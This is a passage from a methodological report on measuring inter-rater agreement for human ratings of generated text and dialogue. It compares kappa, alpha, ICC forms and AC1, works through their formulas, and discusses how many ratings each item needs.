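- MSW, within utterances: the average variance of the scores for one utterance. Here MSW = 1.
- MSR, between raters: n times the variance of the raters' averages, which are 3.5, 2.5 and 4.5. Here MSR = 4 × 1 = 4.
- MSE, error: the variance that remains after removing the differences between utterances and between raters. Here nothing remains, so MSE = 0.

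The three estimates are then

one-way ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW) = 4/7 = 0.57

agreement ICC = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSE + (k/n) × (MSR − MSE)) = 5/8 = 0.63

consistency ICC = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSE) = 5/5 = 1.00

These forms have two sets of names. The one-way, agreement and consistency versions are ICC(1,1), ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1) in one system, and ICC(1), ICC(A,1) and ICC(C,1) in the other. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists ten forms. Half are for the average of several ratings, which is more reliable than a single rating.

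James follows the traditional advice, which is to choose between ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1) according to whether the raters are a sample from a larger population or the only raters of interest. Liljequist and colleagues argue that this distinction doesn't affect the calculation in a reliability study, and that researchers should instead decide whether they need agreement or consistency. They recommend calculating all three forms of the ICC. If the consistency ICC is clearly higher than the agreement ICC, some raters are harsher than others, and both figures are worth reporting.

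### Why one table gives such different answers

| Coefficient | Worked table | Data it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 0% | Any categories, as a plain description |
| Cohen's kappa (A and B) | −0.23 | Two raters, unordered categories |
| Weighted kappa (A and B) | 0.33 linear, 0.71 quadratic | Two raters, ordered scores |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.24 | Several raters, unordered categories, equal numbers of ratings |
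| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.14 nominal, 0.54 ordinal, 0.52 interval | Any number of raters, missing ratings, any type of scale |
| One-way ICC | 0.57 | Numerical scores, different raters for each item |
| Agreement ICC | 0.63 | Numerical scores, same raters, exact scores matter |
| Consistency ICC | 1.00 | Numerical scores, same raters, only relative scores matter |

Most of the spread comes from whether a coefficient gives credit for near misses and whether it counts differences in rater severity. Coefficients that give no credit for near misses are all zero or negative because the raters never match exactly. Among the others, only the consistency ICC reaches 1, because the raters differ only in severity and it is the only coefficient that ignores this difference.

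The smaller gaps are mostly due to having just four utterances. According to the documentation of the *krippendorffsalpha* statistics package, interval alpha arises from the same model as the one-way ICC. The two coefficients estimate the total variance slightly differently, but with thousands of utterances they would be practically equal.

The one-way ICC is lower than the agreement ICC because its formula subtracts an allowance for differences in strictness between groups of raters. When each utterance has its own raters, these differences spread out the utterances' average ratings. In the worked table, the same three people rated every utterance, so there was no such spread, and subtracting the allowance makes the formula underestimate the real differences between utterances.

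The right coefficient depends on how a developer will use the scores. If they keep every utterance that scores at least 4, they would keep two utterances using A's scores, one using B's and three using C's. Severity matters a great deal here, so a consistency ICC of 1.00 would be badly misleading. If they instead have one person rate everything and keep the better half, they would keep the same two utterances whichever rater they chose, so an agreement ICC of 0.63 would understate how reliable the ratings are for this purpose.

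Amidei and colleagues make a related case for reporting correlations alongside agreement. They argue that strict agreement is too much to expect, because two people can hold different but equally valid opinions about a text, and that it is enough if one judge's scores predict another's. The correlation between any two raters in the worked table is 1. They also quote the traditional objection, from Krippendorff, that correlation measures whether scores follow any straight line, while agreement requires them to be equal. Correlation even ignores differences in how widely raters spread their scores. If one person scores three utterances 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is still 1, while the consistency ICC is 0.80.

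The argument is persuasive when everyone rates every utterance, because a constant difference in severity then cancels out. But crowd projects usually give each person a small share of the utterances. An utterance that happens to go to B can then score two points lower than it would have with C, which is an error in the data even if B's standards are legitimate.

Researchers can also misread how a coefficient treats differences in rater severity. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers rate 200 dialogues about films on 18 criteria, with about five people per dialogue. The one-way ICC was 0.00 for 17 of the criteria. A second model, with a separate term for each rater's severity, put the reliability of a single rating between 0.12 and 0.30, and ordinal alpha was between 0.14 and 0.28.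 They conclude that differences in severity kept the one-way ICC from detecting a real signal, and that the other two measures discount such differences.

The formulas do not support that explanation. The second model's coefficient still counts differences in severity as error, because its denominator includes the variance between raters, and the worked table shows that these differences lower ordinal alpha too. With dialogues assigned to raters at random, all three figures should be close. The worst case for the one-way ICC is that the same five people rated every dialogue. Even then, severity could reduce a reliability of 0.30 to zero only if its variance were about 1.5 times the total variance, which is impossible because the total includes it. A fault in fitting the one-way model is a more likely cause of the zeros. The other two measures describe these ratings better, and they show a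 weak but nonzero signal.

### When nearly every item is good

Chance-corrected coefficients also depend on the mix of items. Suppose two raters mark 100 utterances as good or bad and agree on 90. Each rater is the harsher one in five of the 10 disagreements.

| | Both say good | Both say bad | Split | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
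| Skewed | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the skewed case, each rater calls 95% of the utterances good. Two raters who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the utterances, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1 in response to this behaviour. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance, which *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) gives as

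Pe = Σ ps(1 − ps) / (q − 1)

where ps is the share of all ratings in category s and q is the number of categories. As one category takes over, kappa's expected agreement rises towards 1, while Gwet's falls towards 0. AC1 therefore stays close to raw agreement. It is 0.80 in the balanced case and 0.89 in the skewed one. A version called AC2 adds partial credit for ordered scores. For the four utterances and three raters of the worked table, where there is no exact agreement to begin with, AC1 is −0.19 and solves nothing.

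Kappa's fall, which many researchers regard as a paradox, is informative when ratings are used to select data. In the skewed case each rater would discard five utterances, and the two lists would have none in common. These ratings would not help a developer find the bad utterances, and kappa reflects that better than 0.89 does. The disagreement matters less if the aim is only to describe the dataset, because both raters put the share of good utterances at 95%.

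AC1 also increases when a category nobody uses is added, a weakness Artstein and Poesio describe in the older coefficient S. If the form in the balanced case had offered a third option that neither rater chose, AC1 would be 0.87 instead of 0.80, and kappa would not change.

The choice of coefficient can reverse a study's conclusion. In *StagePilot* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), pairs of people judged whether simulated dialogues seemed human. In one pair, one person said yes to every dialogue and the other to 90% of them. The table reports their agreement as 90% and their AC1 as −0.05, but −0.05 is the value of Scott's pi, and AC1 for those percentages is 0.89. Cohen's kappa would be exactly 0, as *ragR* notes it always is when one rater uses a single category and the other uses both. Another pair said yes to everything, and the table reports 100% agreement with a coefficient of 0.00.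 AC1 would be 1, while kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. Readers who trusted the AC1 label would conclude that both pairs agreed no more than chance, even by a measure designed for skewed data.

### What automatic filtering does to the coefficients

Automatic filtering skews the set of utterances that raters see, because it is designed to remove bad ones. In the balanced case, the 45 utterances that both raters call bad might all be gibberish that software can catch. If software removes them before the rating starts, 45 agreed good utterances and 10 disputed ones are left. The raters judge these 55 exactly as before, but raw agreement is now 82%, expected agreement is 83%, and kappa has dropped from 0.80 to −0.10.

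The ICC falls for a similar reason. It compares the variance between items with the total, and filtering cuts off the bottom of the quality range. Suppose that before filtering the true quality of submissions has a variance of 1.5 and a single rating has an error variance of 1.5, with severity included in the error:

ICC before filtering = 1.5 / (1.5 + 1.5) = 0.50

If filtering reduces the variance in quality to 0.5 and the raters are as accurate as ever, then

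ICC after filtering = 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.25

The typical error in a rating is about 1.2 points in both cases (the square root of 1.5). This effect, called restriction of range, also applies to alpha. In the worked table, removing the best and worst utterances lowers the agreement ICC from 0.63 to 0.33, although the remaining scores are unchanged. The consistency ICC stays at 1.00 only because these invented raters make no errors apart from severity.

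This calculation assumes that raters are equally accurate on all submissions. With real data the fall could be steeper, because raters probably agree more on gibberish than on a slightly awkward sentence. Filtering out the gibberish would then remove the items with the least error, so the average error would be higher among those that remain.

A project with strict filters can therefore report lower agreement than one with no filters, even if its raters are just as careful. Comparing the two coefficients, or holding both to the same published cut-off, would penalise the stricter project for its filtering. Reporting the error in scale points as well as the ICC would avoid this, since an error of 1.2 points means the same before and after filtering.

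The lower coefficient is still correct for the filtered data. At an ICC of 0.25, a single rating is a poor guide to which of the remaining utterances are better, and the developer has to choose among those. Mixing the rejected gibberish back into the rating task would raise the ICC to 0.50 again, but it would not make the choice easier.

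## How much do raters agree in practice, and what does low agreement mean?

Published agreement on the quality of generated text is mostly low. Amidei and colleagues (2019) surveyed 135 generation papers from 2008 to 2018 and averaged the agreement coefficients that 24 of them reported. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.62 over five papers, Fleiss' kappa 0.53 over five and Cohen's kappa 0.40 over four. All three are below 0.67, a common minimum for reliable data. The only average above 0.67 was 0.69 for percentage agreement, but the minimum does not apply to that measure because it does not correct for chance.

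These averages are a rough guide at best. Cohen's kappa alone ranged from 0.10 to 0.88, and some of the papers used unsuitable coefficients. If researchers are more willing to publish a coefficient they are pleased with, agreement was probably lower in the 111 papers that reported none.

Reporting has improved since but remains patchy. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of human annotation from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. They report that papers still often omit agreement values, especially when people judge a model's output rather than a new dataset.

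### The usual cut-offs

To interpret an agreement coefficient, researchers usually use one of two scales, Krippendorff's (1980) or Landis and Koch's (1977).

| Coefficient | Krippendorff | Landis and Koch |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Discard | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Discard | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Discard | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Discard | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.66 | Discard | Substantial |
| 0.67 to 0.80 | Tentative | Substantial |
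| Over 0.80 | Good | Almost perfect |

The same ratings can therefore show "substantial" agreement on one scale and be unreliable enough to discard on the other. Neither scale is based on a calculation of how much error a particular use can tolerate. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, call the cutoffs arbitrary and note that Krippendorff first proposed 0.67 very cautiously and later described even 0.80 as "a pretty low standard".

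A single cut-off also doesn't adjust for which coefficient a paper uses or how much the items vary in quality, and both can change the result a great deal for equally careful raters. Some papers also use more lenient labels than Krippendorff's. *SocialPersona* (2026), a test of personalised responses, calls values from 0.67 to 0.80 "moderate" and anything lower "tentative", although results below 0.67 should be discarded under Krippendorff's scale. Kunilovskaya's team describe their own alpha of 0.585 as commonly regarded as decent.

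### Recent figures

CRSArena-Eval is a recent, well-documented dataset of rated dialogue. To build it, Joko (2026, *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access*) had 109 Prolific workers judge 467 conversations between people and nine systems that recommend items such as films. At least three workers made each judgement. Workers had to pass a quiz on the criteria, and Joko excluded any who matched experts on fewer than 30% of hidden test questions. The table compares the results with those for an earlier dataset, AB-ReDial, on the same criteria.

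| Criterion | Alpha, CRSArena-Eval | Alpha, AB-ReDial |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a response | 0.612 | 0.526 |
| Interestingness of a response | 0.375 | 0.209 |
| Understanding of the user's request | 0.496 | 0.318 |
| Task completion | 0.482 | 0.346 |
| Efficiency | 0.289 | 0.226 |
| Arousing interest in something new | 0.226 | 0.247 |
| Overall impression | 0.572 | 0.321 |

The average alpha for CRSArena-Eval is 0.436. Joko gives 0.327 for AB-ReDial, although the seven values in the table average 0.313, and takes CRSArena-Eval's higher average as a sign of better annotation. That may explain some of the gap, but CRSArena-Eval also deliberately includes systems of varying quality, whereas AB-ReDial consists of conversations between two people. A wider range of quality raises alpha even when raters are no more accurate, just as filtering out gibberish lowers it. The AB-ReDial figures are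 probably the better guide for a developer who collects dialogues written by people.

Agreement can be low even on a question that seems mostly factual. Raters judged efficiency by whether the system suggested something matching the user's interests within the first three interactions, yet alpha was only 0.289. Raters may have had to guess what the user's interests were. If few systems met the criterion, the skew towards one answer would also have lowered alpha.

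Joko also reports that the first three workers reached agreement on 92% of the judgements, presumably meaning that at least two of them chose the same score. This is a weak test of agreement, even though 92% looks much better than 0.436, because three people picking scores at random would produce such a majority about 73% of the time, given the number of options on each question.

Other recent studies report both higher and lower agreement than these. In *SocialPersona*, three annotators rated 30 dialogue responses, with an alpha of 0.79 for fluency, 0.71 for concreteness and 0.65 for how well a response covered the user's interests. With so few responses, a few different judgements could change any of these values noticeably. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments, and pairs of raters agreed 56% of the time. Alpha was only 0.118 because chance alone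 gives about 50% agreement on a two-way choice. Agreement was also low for Müller and colleagues' film dialogues, with ordinal alphas between 0.14 and 0.28.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares crowd workers with other human coders on 20 texts from each of 14 papers. The mean alpha between the two groups was 0.199. This measures agreement between the groups rather than within the crowd, and two groups can each be consistent but apply different standards.

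Agreement was similar a decade ago. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) had three crowd workers score each computer-written utterance from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and overall quality. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.45, which they called moderate on Landis and Koch's scale. The main text does not name the form of ICC, so readers cannot tell whether it counts it as disagreement when some raters score more harshly than others. Raters gave 79% of the utterances high marks for informativeness, and low marks were rare. This narrow range of scores probably lowered the ICC.

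### Error or legitimate variation?

Many projects treat disagreement as the raters' fault. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of annotation managers who responded to low agreement by rejecting the work of large numbers of annotators and refusing to pay them. A milder view is that the rating procedure is at fault. According to *RankME*, earlier research tended to attribute inconsistent ratings to individual preference, but a different rating method made them more consistent. Raters' preferences presumably don't change with the method, so the original method must have caused at least some of the disagreement.

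Amidei and colleagues came to the opposite view while trying to write better instructions. Their annotators judged questions about a paragraph of text for grammar, comprehensibility, fluency and pertinence (whether the paragraph answers the question). In each of three rounds, four people judged a new batch of questions, and the researchers then discussed the disagreements and revised the instructions. When seven people judged a final ten questions, agreement was still below 0.67 on every criterion and as low as 0.11 on one. Over all 100 questions, the researchers counted 55 disagreements about language and 78 about pertinence.

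They sorted the causes into five groups:

- Style and taste. Some British annotators found "in what city?" awkward and wanted "in which city?"
- Background knowledge. "How many Time incarnations can a Lord have?" is scrambled, but viewers of *Doctor Who* understood it.
- Personal assumptions. "Which team finished the regular season?" made no sense to annotators who assumed that every team finishes.
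- Common-sense inference. A paragraph gave the city where a book was printed, and the question asked where it was first published. Most annotators treated these as the same place, but one did not.
- Attention to detail. A question about the "Palace of Four Windows" passed as pertinent with annotators who did not notice that the paragraph called it the Palace of the Four Winds.

The researchers conclude that this kind of disagreement is part of language, and that instructions strict enough to remove it would push developers towards unnatural text. They suggest setting an expected range of agreement for each task. Agreement below the range would suggest that the ratings are unreliable, and agreement above it would suggest that the task was too constrained to be interesting. They admit that there is no general way to find the range.

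The argument is convincing for "which" and "what", but much less so for the palace. An annotator who overlooks "Windows" has made a mistake, and the same inattention would lead them to accept "expensive" where the meaning representation (MR) has "cheap". The paper also cites an experiment in which two experts applied a 449-page scheme for annotating grammar and still disagreed. The experiment found that the main limit was how hard it is to conform to a well-defined scheme. This is better evidence that even careful people make errors than that they hold different valid opinions.

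Asking raters the same question twice indicates how much disagreement can arise without any difference in taste. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own choices only 68% of the time. Two people with identical tastes who were equally inconsistent would agree with each other 68% of the time. On an evenly split choice, this amounts to an agreement coefficient of 0.36. The estimate is rough, but it shows that a low coefficient is poor evidence of wide differences in opinion.

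Low agreement sometimes comes from a single rater. Three annotators checked whether English statements in *TRILOGUE* were true, false or impossible to decide from a source article, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.317. Two of them had a Cohen's kappa of 0.835 with each other, while the third chose "false" less often. Because the statements could be checked against an article, the third annotator was probably mistaken or used the labels differently. If the annotators had instead rated how natural the statements sounded, the same kappas could have come from one person with unusual but defensible standards.

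*We need to consider disagreement in evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) traces disagreement to the annotator, the data and the context, and argues that more than one answer is often correct. Most rating projects probably contain both valid disagreement and mistakes. The proportion of each matters for deciding what to fix, but it makes less difference to how reliable an utterance's score is. If three raters disagree and none of them is wrong, three others would probably still give a different average, so the score is uncertain.

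### Would correlation be a better test?

Amidei and colleagues recommend reporting correlation alongside agreement. In their best example, the same three experts scored 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement, was 0.52, but the correlation was 0.98. When the experts differed, the second consistently scored higher than the first, and the third higher than the second.

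The size of that contrast owes something to their choice of correlation, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma. It compares every pair of items, leaves out pairs to which either judge gave equal scores, and counts the rest:

gamma = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (pairs in the same order + pairs in opposite order)

Gamma counts only pairs of utterances in which both judges see a difference, and a coarse scale can leave very few of them. Suppose two judges mark ten utterances as fluent or not. One rejects a single utterance, and the other rejects that one and four more. They disagree on four of the ten, and Cohen's kappa is 0.20. Both judges see a difference in only five of the 45 pairs, but they order all five the same way, so gamma is a perfect 1. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0.33. Amidei and colleagues acknowledge that gamma tends to be higher than other correlations.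 In their own pilot, three native speakers had a perfect gamma for fluency and an agreement below 0.4, though they rated only ten questions, on a yes-or-no scale.

Crowdsourcing raises a more serious difficulty, because severity does not cancel out when different people rate different utterances. Suppose that true quality has a variance of 1, rater severity also has a variance of 1, and all other error has a variance of 0.5. For two people who rate the same long list, severity drops out of the correlation:

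correlation = 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

If each utterance goes to whoever is available, severity counts as error in its score:

reliability of one score = 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.40

Suppose one utterance is truly a full point better than another. If rating errors are normally distributed, a single rater who scores both will put them in the wrong order about 16% of the time. If a different person scores each, this rises to 28%. The correlation of 0.67 describes the single-rater case, but a developer who selects crowd-rated data is usually comparing scores from different raters.

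The figures for CRSArena-Eval suggest that, for crowd data, a correlation may add little to what alpha already shows. On every criterion, the Pearson correlation that Joko reports is within 0.02 of alpha. The more likely reason is that each column of scores combined many workers' ratings, so differences in severity lowered the correlation as much as they lowered alpha, though it is also possible that the workers hardly differed in severity. A correlation between columns that combine many workers' ratings does not isolate the shared ordering that Amidei and colleagues want to measure.

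Their point is still useful in practice. If a worker who tends to score low has legitimate standards, a developer can subtract that worker's average before combining scores. In the example above, with 20 utterances assigned at random to each person, this would raise the reliability of a single score from 0.40 to about 0.63. This works only if the data record who gave each score.

### Annotation as measurement

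Harvey and colleagues argue that annotation is a form of measurement, and that agreement between raters is only one check on it. A team first defines the concept it wants to measure, then turns the definition into an instrument (questions, a scale and instructions), applies it to the data, and finally checks whether the results are reliable and valid. Agreement is evidence that the results are reliable, but not that they measure the intended concept.

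Pursuing agreement can make a measurement less valid. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had labelled trial transcripts for remarks that stereotyped women. The team labelled longer stretches of text to improve agreement. As a result, a remark that a lawyer made three times in one exchange counted only once, although the repetition might well influence a jury.

High agreement also does not rule out a halo effect. In the 2017 experiment by Novikova and colleagues, scores for naturalness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.81, close to the 0.84 for naturalness and phrasing a year earlier.

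When annotations do go wrong, Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources. The utterances below illustrate how each might arise in a rating task.

- Error: the annotator does not follow the instructions. A tired worker gives "The Wrestlers is expensive place and all the customer loves" full marks for grammar.
- Ambiguity: the instructions do not settle the answer. "The Wrestlers is a cheap pub" omits the customer rating, and the form asks for "enough" useful information without explaining how much is enough.
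- Impossibility: the data do not settle the answer. The BAGEL dataset contains "X is a moderately priced restaurant in X", with placeholders for the names, and a rater cannot tell how natural the full sentence would sound.
- Subjectivity: the answer depends on the annotator's own values or tastes. One reader finds "caters for everyone, including families with small children" welcoming, and another finds it long-winded.
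- Identity: the annotation comes from the wrong kind of annotator. A worker asked how much they like "The Wrestlers does a cheap tea" submits a language model's score. It may equal the score that most people would give, but the project wanted a person's preference.

All five causes can produce the same low coefficient, but they need different remedies. Annotators who make errors can be retrained or removed, and the wrong kind of annotator can be removed. Ambiguity requires clearer instructions, because removing the people who disagreed about "enough" would leave the next group with the same unclear question. If an item is impossible, the developer has to repair it, here by restoring the restaurant's name, or drop it.

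To address subjectivity, Harvey and colleagues suggest improving the instructions or the categories. This is the advice that conflicts most with the view of Amidei and colleagues, who fear that stricter instructions would suppress real differences in taste. The better approach depends on what the developer wants to measure. If the system must follow a company's house style, the instructions should define that style, and raters' personal taste becomes irrelevant. If it must please the public, the range of opinion is part of the result, and the developer should collect more opinions before relying on an average.

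To find out why agreement is low, Harvey and colleagues recommend adding an option for items that nobody can judge and asking some raters the same questions again later. If raters contradict their earlier answers, the cause is more likely to be inattention or indecision than a stable preference. Consistent answers are harder to interpret, because someone who misread the instructions the first time may misread them the same way again. Asking a few raters to explain their scores would help distinguish misunderstandings from preferences.

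## How many ratings does each item need?

An average of several ratings is more reliable than a single rating because the raters' errors partly cancel out. The size of the gain follows from the variances behind the intraclass correlation (ICC). As before, σ²r is the variance of true quality. Let σ²e be the variance of all error in one rating, including differences in severity if different people rate different utterances. When k people rate an utterance independently, its true quality is the same in all their scores, but the error in their average has a variance of only σ²e / k. So

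reliability of an average of k ratings = σ²r / (σ²r + σ²e / k)

A single rating has the reliability R = σ²r / (σ²r + σ²e). Rewriting the first formula in terms of R gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910:

Rk = kR / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

To find how many raters a target reliability T requires, solve for k:

k = T × (1 − R) / (R × (1 − T))

For a target of 0.8, the number of raters needed is 4 × (1 − R) / R. If R is 0.30, the result is 9.3, so an utterance needs 10 raters. If R is 0.12, it needs 30.

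| Reliability of one rating | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 12 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 4 |

In the earlier example of automatic filtering, removing the worst submissions cut the ICC from 0.50 to 0.25. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 then takes 12 raters per item instead of 4, even though the raters are as careful as before.

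Each extra rating helps less than the one before. Suppose a developer keeps the higher-rated half of a set of utterances, R is 0.30, and quality and rating errors are normally distributed. With one rating each, about 32% of the utterances are wrongly kept or discarded. Three ratings reduce this to 23% and ten to 14%.

In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested the formula on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that people score for similarity in meaning. They collected 13 crowd ratings for every pair, then repeated the process with the same instructions. Krippendorff's alpha between the two rounds was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts. The predictions were also close to the results when Wong and Paritosh estimated R from only two ratings per pair. A developer can therefore have a few hundred utterances rated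 twice in a pilot, estimate R, and work out how many ratings to buy for the rest.

The formula works for averages. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes, so a developer using those would have to repeat the rating or simulate a repeat by resampling each item's existing ratings.

They recommend publishing both figures, because the single-rating reliability describes the rating process and the other describes the averaged scores that people use. The two can differ widely. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), reviewers scored three systems on seven criteria. Alpha was 0.443, low enough to discard the ratings by Krippendorff's scale, while the ICC was 0.888, which the paper calls excellent. That ICC describes an average over the whole panel and ignores differences in how harshly reviewers score. Averaging alone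 could explain the gap if the panel had about ten members. According to the documentation of the statistics package *ICCDesign* (2026), such a figure applies only to an average of as many raters as the study used, so it would not justify trusting two or three of them.

An ICC can be nearly useless for planning if the paper doesn't say which form it used. For example, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues reported an ICC of 0.45 in 2017, with three workers rating each utterance. If 0.45 is the reliability of a single rating, an utterance needs five raters for its average score to reach a reliability of 0.8. If it is the reliability of the average of three ratings, a single rating has a reliability of only 0.21, and an utterance needs 15 raters.

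### The film dialogues

Müller and colleagues report in unusual detail how averaging changes the reliability of crowd ratings of dialogue. They took 200 conversations from ReDial, a collection in which one person recommends films to another, and recruited 124 native English speakers on Prolific to rate them. Each worker read ten dialogues, including a deliberately poor one as a check. The workers scored each dialogue on 18 criteria from 1 to 5, imagining themselves as the person seeking a film. After the researchers removed seven workers, 1,053 evaluations remained, five to eight per dialogue.

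They analysed the scores with a crossed random-effects model, which has the same parts as the ICC model: an overall average, the dialogue, the rater and a remainder. It is "crossed" because each rater judges several dialogues and each dialogue has several raters, which makes it possible to separate a poor dialogue from a strict rater. If D, S and E are the variances of the last three parts, the reliability of one rating is the agreement ICC, D / (D + S + E), and

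reliability of an average of k ratings = D / (D + (S + E) / k)

The table shows some of their results. The last column comes from applying the Spearman-Brown formula to their rounded figures, so its values could be off by one or two raters.

| Criterion | One rating | Average of about five | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 | 10 |
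| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 | 11 |
| Response quality | 0.22 | 0.59 | 15 |
| Explainability | 0.19 | 0.55 | 18 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 | 23 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | 30 |

With five raters, more than many projects use, none of the 18 criteria reached the 0.75 that Müller and colleagues count as good. They paid £3.75 per batch, or about 42p per usable evaluation. At that price, 30 ratings for each of 10,000 dialogues would cost £125,000 before the platform's fees.

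Müller and colleagues conclude that outside readers struggle to judge social qualities such as humanness and rapport. A simpler explanation for humanness is that the recommender in every ReDial conversation was a person, so there may have been little variation to detect. The same raters might do much better on a mixture of dialogues from people and clumsy chatbots.

### Why were the one-way figures zero?

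Müller and colleagues' one-way model gave an ICC of 0.00 for every criterion except transparency. Both models count differences in how severely raters score as error, so those differences cannot be the cause, although Müller and colleagues say they are.

Chance is not a plausible explanation either. According to the study's power analysis, 200 dialogues with five raters each would give an 80% chance of detecting an ICC as low as 0.06. The one-way model gives an ICC of zero when scores for different dialogues vary no more than chance error would produce, which means the ratio of the mean square between dialogues to the mean square within them is about 1. If accuracy really has a reliability of 0.30, that ratio should be about 3.2, and even for humanness it should be about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would be very unlikely for humanness and practically impossible for accuracy.

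A numerical failure would explain the zeros better. Programs usually fit these models by adjusting the variances step by step until the fit stops improving, and this search can stop at the wrong values. An example in *Linear Mixed Effects Models*, a documentation page for the Python statistics library statsmodels, ends with the warning "Gradient optimization failed". Müller and colleagues name the criterion they used for fitting but not the program, so this remains a conjecture. Both models gave 0.22 for transparency, which fits this explanation. If the one-way analysis had mixed up the dialogues, its result for transparency should have been near zero too.

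The released code and ratings should be enough to check whether the zeros came from a fitting mistake. The one-way ICC can be calculated directly from the two mean squares, without a search. If it is about 0.30 for accuracy, the zeros were a fitting mistake.

The advice to average several ratings does not depend on the zeros. But the paper does not report S and E separately, so readers cannot work out how much correcting for severity would help.

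### More raters or more items?

With a fixed budget, every extra rating of one utterance is a rating that another utterance does not get. Which is better depends on the purpose of the ratings. Suppose a developer wants to know the average quality of a large dataset and has N randomly chosen utterances rated K times each. If every rating comes from a different person, then

variance of the overall average = σ²r / N + σ²e / (N × K)

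With a fixed budget of B ratings and K ratings per utterance, the number of utterances N is B / K, and the variance becomes (K × σ²r + σ²e) / B. This is smallest when K is 1. If R is 0.30, collecting five ratings each on a fifth as many utterances would make the margin of error about 48% wider than collecting one rating per utterance.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) examined nearly 140,000 ratings that professional translators gave to machine translations. It simulated many studies from these ratings and measured stability as the chance that a repeat study would put systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. Rating each translation once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

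Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, reached the same conclusion for computer-written summaries. Sixty crowd workers scored summaries of 100 news articles. The summaries came from four systems and a human-written reference. For coherence on a seven-point scale, alpha was only 0.22. Yet when they split the ratings into halves with no workers or articles in common, the average scores of the five sources had a correlation of 0.96 between the halves. The correlation was high partly because the sources' averages were far apart, ranging from 3.52 to 5.25.

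Recent work on emotion labels in dialogue also supports labelling more items rather than collecting more labels for each. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tests how well a few people's labels predict a whole panel's labels. In all three of its datasets, a second additional label improved the prediction by only about a third as much as the first. In all 15 simulated budgets, spreading a fixed number of labels over more items worked better than concentrating them on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. The paper warns against treating this as a universal rule.

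The opposite advice comes from research on comparing language models with the full range of human opinion. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated two models. One reproduced resampled human ratings, and the other did the same with 30% of its responses changed at random. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell the two apart. For 350 conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, 1,000 ratings in total were enough when the comparison used the distribution of answers for each conversation. The best result came from collecting 100 ratings on each of only ten conversations.

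Estimating a distribution of opinion is a different task from estimating an average, and it takes many opinions. The simulation may also favour collecting more ratings per item over rating more items, because the worse model's errors are spread at random across all items. Real systems fail badly on some inputs and hardly at all on others, so ten conversations could easily miss the failures.

Even for this purpose, the best number of ratings per item varies. When Pandita and colleagues scored the models by how often they matched the majority label on social media comments, one rating per comment worked best. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) applied a similar simulation to seven datasets. One dataset needed as few as 200 ratings, at one per item, while another needed at least 10,000, at 50 to 100 per item. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges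 Worth?* (2026) also notes that how best to divide a budget depends on the objective.

When selecting individual utterances, a developer who has more than they need can also do better by rating more of them fewer times each. Suppose they want 1,000 good utterances, can afford 6,000 ratings, and R is 0.30. If they rate 2,000 utterances three times each and keep the better half, the average true quality of those they keep will be about 0.60 standard deviations above that of the whole pool. If they rate 6,000 utterances once each and keep the best sixth, it will be 0.82 above, because having more utterances to choose from more than makes up for the noisier scores.

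The advantage shrinks if the developer has to pay for the surplus utterances. It is also an advantage in average quality, so many poor utterances would still get through. A test set in which every item must be sound needs more ratings per item. For such a set, it makes sense to rate everything two or three times and spend the rest of the budget on more ratings for utterances near the cut-off, because a fourth rating is unlikely to lift an utterance that three people scored 1 above it.

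### Which raters should see which items?

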